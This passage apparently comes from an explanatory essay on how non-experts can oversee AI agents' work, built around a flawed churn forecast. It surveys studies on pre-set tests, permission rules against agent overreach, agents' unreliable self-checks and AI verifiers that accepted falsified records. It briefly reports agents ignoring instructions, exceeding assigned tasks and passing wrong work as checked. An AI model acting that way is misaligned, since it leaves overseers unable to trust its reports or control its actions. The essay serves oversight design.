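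Checking an agent's work at intermediate points may also save time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the work along the way shortened tasks by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early correction presumably stops the agent from building on a mistake. For the forecast, the agent could pause after assembling the customer table so the manager could look up ten people she knows. She would find a wrong cancellation date, but the voucher column would look correct because those customers did receive vouchers.

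### Tests and rules set before the run

People who write a test in advance don't have to rely on someone noticing something odd in a finished report. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues writes a single line before each run to define when the work is done, for example when a particular test passes and nothing outside one file has changed. Others use hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points. Hooks run every time, even though an agent may disregard a written instruction in a long run.

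The marketing manager could test her forecast without understanding how it works. She would give the agent a copy of the sales records as they stood on 30 September last year and ask it to rank the remaining customers by how likely they were to cancel. Then she would count how many of the top 1,000 cancelled between October and December. About 180 of the roughly 11,460 customers cancelled in those months, so a random list would have about 16 of them in its top 1,000. A useful forecast should have far more. The forecast that relied on vouchers would do no better than chance, because none of the remaining customers had received one.

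This test might take an hour. It works only if the company kept a copy of its records from September, since deleting the later sales from today's records wouldn't remove vouchers that staff had marked since then. The manager would also have to know about the test, but an analyst could write it up once, in perhaps four hours, for everyone at the company who orders forecasts. Checking ten forecasts a month would then take ten hours of non-experts' time instead of 20 hours of the analyst's. Park and colleagues found that developers did something similar when they turned comments they kept repeating into automatic checks.

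A cruder test, which takes five minutes, is for people to record their own view before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues propose this to keep the AI's answer from shaping theirs. If the manager had written down that she expected about 700 cancellations next year, and the forecast implied only half as many, she would find it harder to explain away the difference.

The best evidence for fixed tests comes from computer networks. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, built a system that accepts an agent's change only after it collects new readings from the right parts of the network. In 45 runs, 32 of them successful, its decisions always matched those of an independent evaluator. A comparison method that used only the record of the agent's commands couldn't confirm any of the 32 successes. In another 27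 cases, the readings looked satisfactory but were out of date, swapped or from the wrong router. Fixed rules rejected all 27, whereas a method that checked only the contents of the readings accepted them all. The 97% in the coffee forecast likewise looks satisfactory if nobody checks where it came from.

The manager's own test can miss errors. If she and the agent both count paused customers as having left, the forecast could pass her test and still lead to offers going to people who never meant to leave.

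Rules about an agent's actions are less useful when people put off deciding what to allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 81% of them and blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve or reject each action blocked 60%, and those with an automated review blocked 54%. The few "never" rules, however, stopped 31 unwanted actions without anyone having to pay attention.

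Writing rules didn't save much time either. Including setup, the rule-writers spent an average of 129 seconds on 18 actions, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved each one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so the rule-writers apparently didn't realize they were less well protected. Some rule-writers were not randomly assigned to their group, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

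### A second AI as checker

Most people can't write tests for work outside their expertise, but they can ask an AI to check it. Agents already check their own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The researchers reran each task up to the agent's first complete solution, scored that solution, and compared the score with the result of the agent's own checks.

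The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those, so they fixed only about 30% of all wrong solutions. Even so, the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete attempt and the last.

When a check reported an error, the error was real 93% of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. The second figure is low partly because the tasks were hard and the agents' first solutions were right only about a third of the time. If 80% of them had been right, a solution that passed the same checks would have been correct about 90% of the time. A supervisor therefore has good reason to act when an agent reports an error, but "all checks passed" is much weaker evidence that the work is correct, especially on a difficult task.

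A separate AI doesn't automatically do better. Zhang and colleagues also took six valid records of network changes and made four altered versions of each. One version had out-of-date readings, one had a later reading that contradicted an earlier one, and two misstated where the evidence came from. Two AI verifiers judged every record three times and accepted all 24 altered records and all six valid ones. A simple rule-based check rejected the 24 altered records and accepted the six valid ones.

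That comparison favours the rules, because the researchers wrote them for these four faults and the rules would not catch any others. The verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, are also much weaker than today's strongest models. But the faults were visible in the records, and the verifiers missed all of them. If somebody can state precisely what would make a result unacceptable, it is safer to write a rule for it than to rely on an AI to notice it.

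A carefully designed AI checker can agree with human judges as often as they agree with each other. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that did so when checking agents that carry out tasks on websites. It wrongly accepted between 1% and 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier checkers. However, the human judgements are imperfect. People can also usually see whether an agent put the right item in a shopping basket, which isn't true of leakage in a forecast.

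About half of the improvement came from better lists of criteria. An AI writes the list from the task alone, because if it sees what the agent did, it tends to fit the criteria to that behaviour. It then looks for the most relevant evidence on each criterion separately. An expert needed three weeks and 32 experiments to get this right. An AI research agent reached about 70% of the expert's quality in a day, but missed some of the most important design ideas.

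The marketing manager could use the same method. She could show one AI only her request and ask it to list the requirements for a sound forecast of cancellations, then ask another AI to check the agent's work against each requirement. This might take half an hour. Developers in the threads that Park and colleagues studied do something similar, using reviewers from different companies and checking each concern, such as security or missing tests, in a separate pass.

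A good model would very likely put leakage on the list. But the records alone don't show when the voucher goes out, so the check works only if the AI asks the manager or she describes the columns in advance. Rosset and colleagues found that AI-written lists also tend to include requirements nobody asked for, and an outsider may not be able to tell a serious objection from an irrelevant one. If the two AIs disagree about the method, the manager needs a person who can decide between them.

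### Sending selected results to a specialist

Specialists have limited time, so a company has to choose which work to send them. Suppose staff at the coffee company delegate 40 analyses a month outside their own fields, and eight are faulty. An analyst needs two hours to review each analysis and catches 90% of the faults.

| What the analyst reviews | Hours a month | Faults caught | Faulty results still in use |
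|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 80 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 at random | 20 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| The 10 riskiest, if they include 5 of the 8 faulty ones | 20 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Reviewing everything takes half of a full-time job. Reviewing the riskiest results catches more than twice as many faults as reviewing a random sample in the same time, but only if the company can tell which results are risky. If the manager picks the ten she doubts most, she may do no better than chance, since people who miss a fault are usually confident that there isn't one. It is safer to choose by things she can observe, such as how much money depends on the result, whether anyone can reverse the decision, and whether the work has passed a standard test. Faults do the most damage in the results with the most at stake, even if those results aren't the most likely to contain them.

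Of the two cheaper options, only a random sample can show how often work that nobody considered risky is faulty. Getting a useful estimate takes months. Two faults in ten reviews are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%, while 12 faults in 60 reviews, after six months, would narrow the range to roughly 11% to 32%. A sensible compromise might be to spend eight of the ten monthly reviews on the riskiest results and two on a random sample, though the sample would then take years to become informative.

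The analyst could also review the agent's plans. If each takes ten minutes to read, the analyst could read all 40 in under seven hours and would probably question the voucher column. This review would still miss faults that arise while the agent carries out a plan. Nobody seems to have compared reviewing plans with reviewing results when people check work outside their expertise, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

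Mitchell and colleagues propose that a reviewer should have the expertise to evaluate the work and should not benefit from its approval. The marketing manager meets neither requirement, because she can't judge the forecast and wants to send her offers this week. They also suggest planting known errors to find out how many a reviewer catches. Planting twenty errors over several months would give the company a rough catch rate for the analyst, which it could otherwise only guess. But they warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the scores to judge people's performance. The company would also have to make sure that nobody acted on a planted error.

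### Training and study guides

If no specialist is available, the outsider could learn more herself. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 179 students, mostly in engineering. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Those who could use only ChatGPT averaged 56% on the final exam, and those who could use anything except a language model averaged 48%. Twenty people dropped out of the group without language models and nine out of the ChatGPT group, so the remaining students may not have been fully comparable.

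Skill at using AI predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan define this skill as the ability to write precise requests, filter and verify the answers, and refine both. They conclude that companies should give staff short training in it. The trial didn't test that advice, because nobody received such training and the students who already had the skill may have differed in other ways. It is also unclear how the skill was measured, because the paper lists it among the students' self-assessments in one place and describes it as inferred from their behaviour in another. Because the subject was language models, students who were good with ChatGPT may also have had a head start.

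The trial also measured what people learned, which is different from whether they could find faults in an agent's work. Someone who questions an AI well may learn a subject faster, but she still has to learn it before she can check work in that subject.

Anand and Idan randomly assigned some beginners in the ChatGPT group to receive a map of the essential topics and a suggested order for studying them. These beginners averaged 45% on the exam, against 38% for those without the map. The difference was only weakly significant, so it may be due to chance. The map seemed to help most among beginners with the least skill in using AI. Another group had to study for an extra hour each day and averaged 37%, so the three extra hours did not raise scores.

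The marketing manager could use a one-page guide to how forecasts go wrong. It would help her check when each piece of information became available and compare the forecast's accuracy with that of predicting that no customers will leave. The guide might take 20 minutes to read, less time than a general course on AI, but nobody has tested whether it would help her find the fault.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching people which errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output. They also propose breaks, rotation and shifts, which address tiredness but would not help a manager who lacks the expertise to see what is wrong with the voucher column.

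### Limits on what outsiders may delegate

Much of the advice on supervising AI assumes the supervisor knows the subject. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Weiss (2026) advises people who delegate to AI to review at least a sample of the output, but says this advice assumes a domain expert and doesn't directly apply to novices. If a novice's review can't find the likely faults, an employer may need to restrict what the novice delegates or how she uses the result.

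*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human checks to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of an action, and reviewing some actions in batches. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) favours drafts, dry runs and recoverable deletion wherever a task permits them, with explicit approval for high-impact actions such as transferring money. Neither discusses in detail how much the person giving approval knows about the work.

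The coffee company could set rules for when an agent's work needs checking. The manager might be free to delegate any forecast for her own planning. Before a forecast decides who receives an offer, it would have to pass the test on old records, and above a certain budget the analyst would also have to approve it. An agent could draft a supplier contract, but a solicitor would read it before the manager signed. She could also send the offers to 300 customers first to limit the loss if the list is worthless.

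These limits have drawbacks. A rule that sends every result to a specialist brings back the wait that many people use agents to avoid. A rule based on money would let most small jobs through at once, including some with expensive mistakes, such as a short script that emails every customer the wrong price.

The Singapore Consensus suggests relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate that they are reliable. When people use agents for work outside their expertise, the company would need to be careful about what counts as a demonstration. The marketing manager's approval of fifty forecasts would be almost no evidence of reliability, because she would have approved the worthless one too. The company would have a much better reason to let her go ahead on her own if fifty forecasts had passed the test on old records and the analyst had reviewed a few of them.
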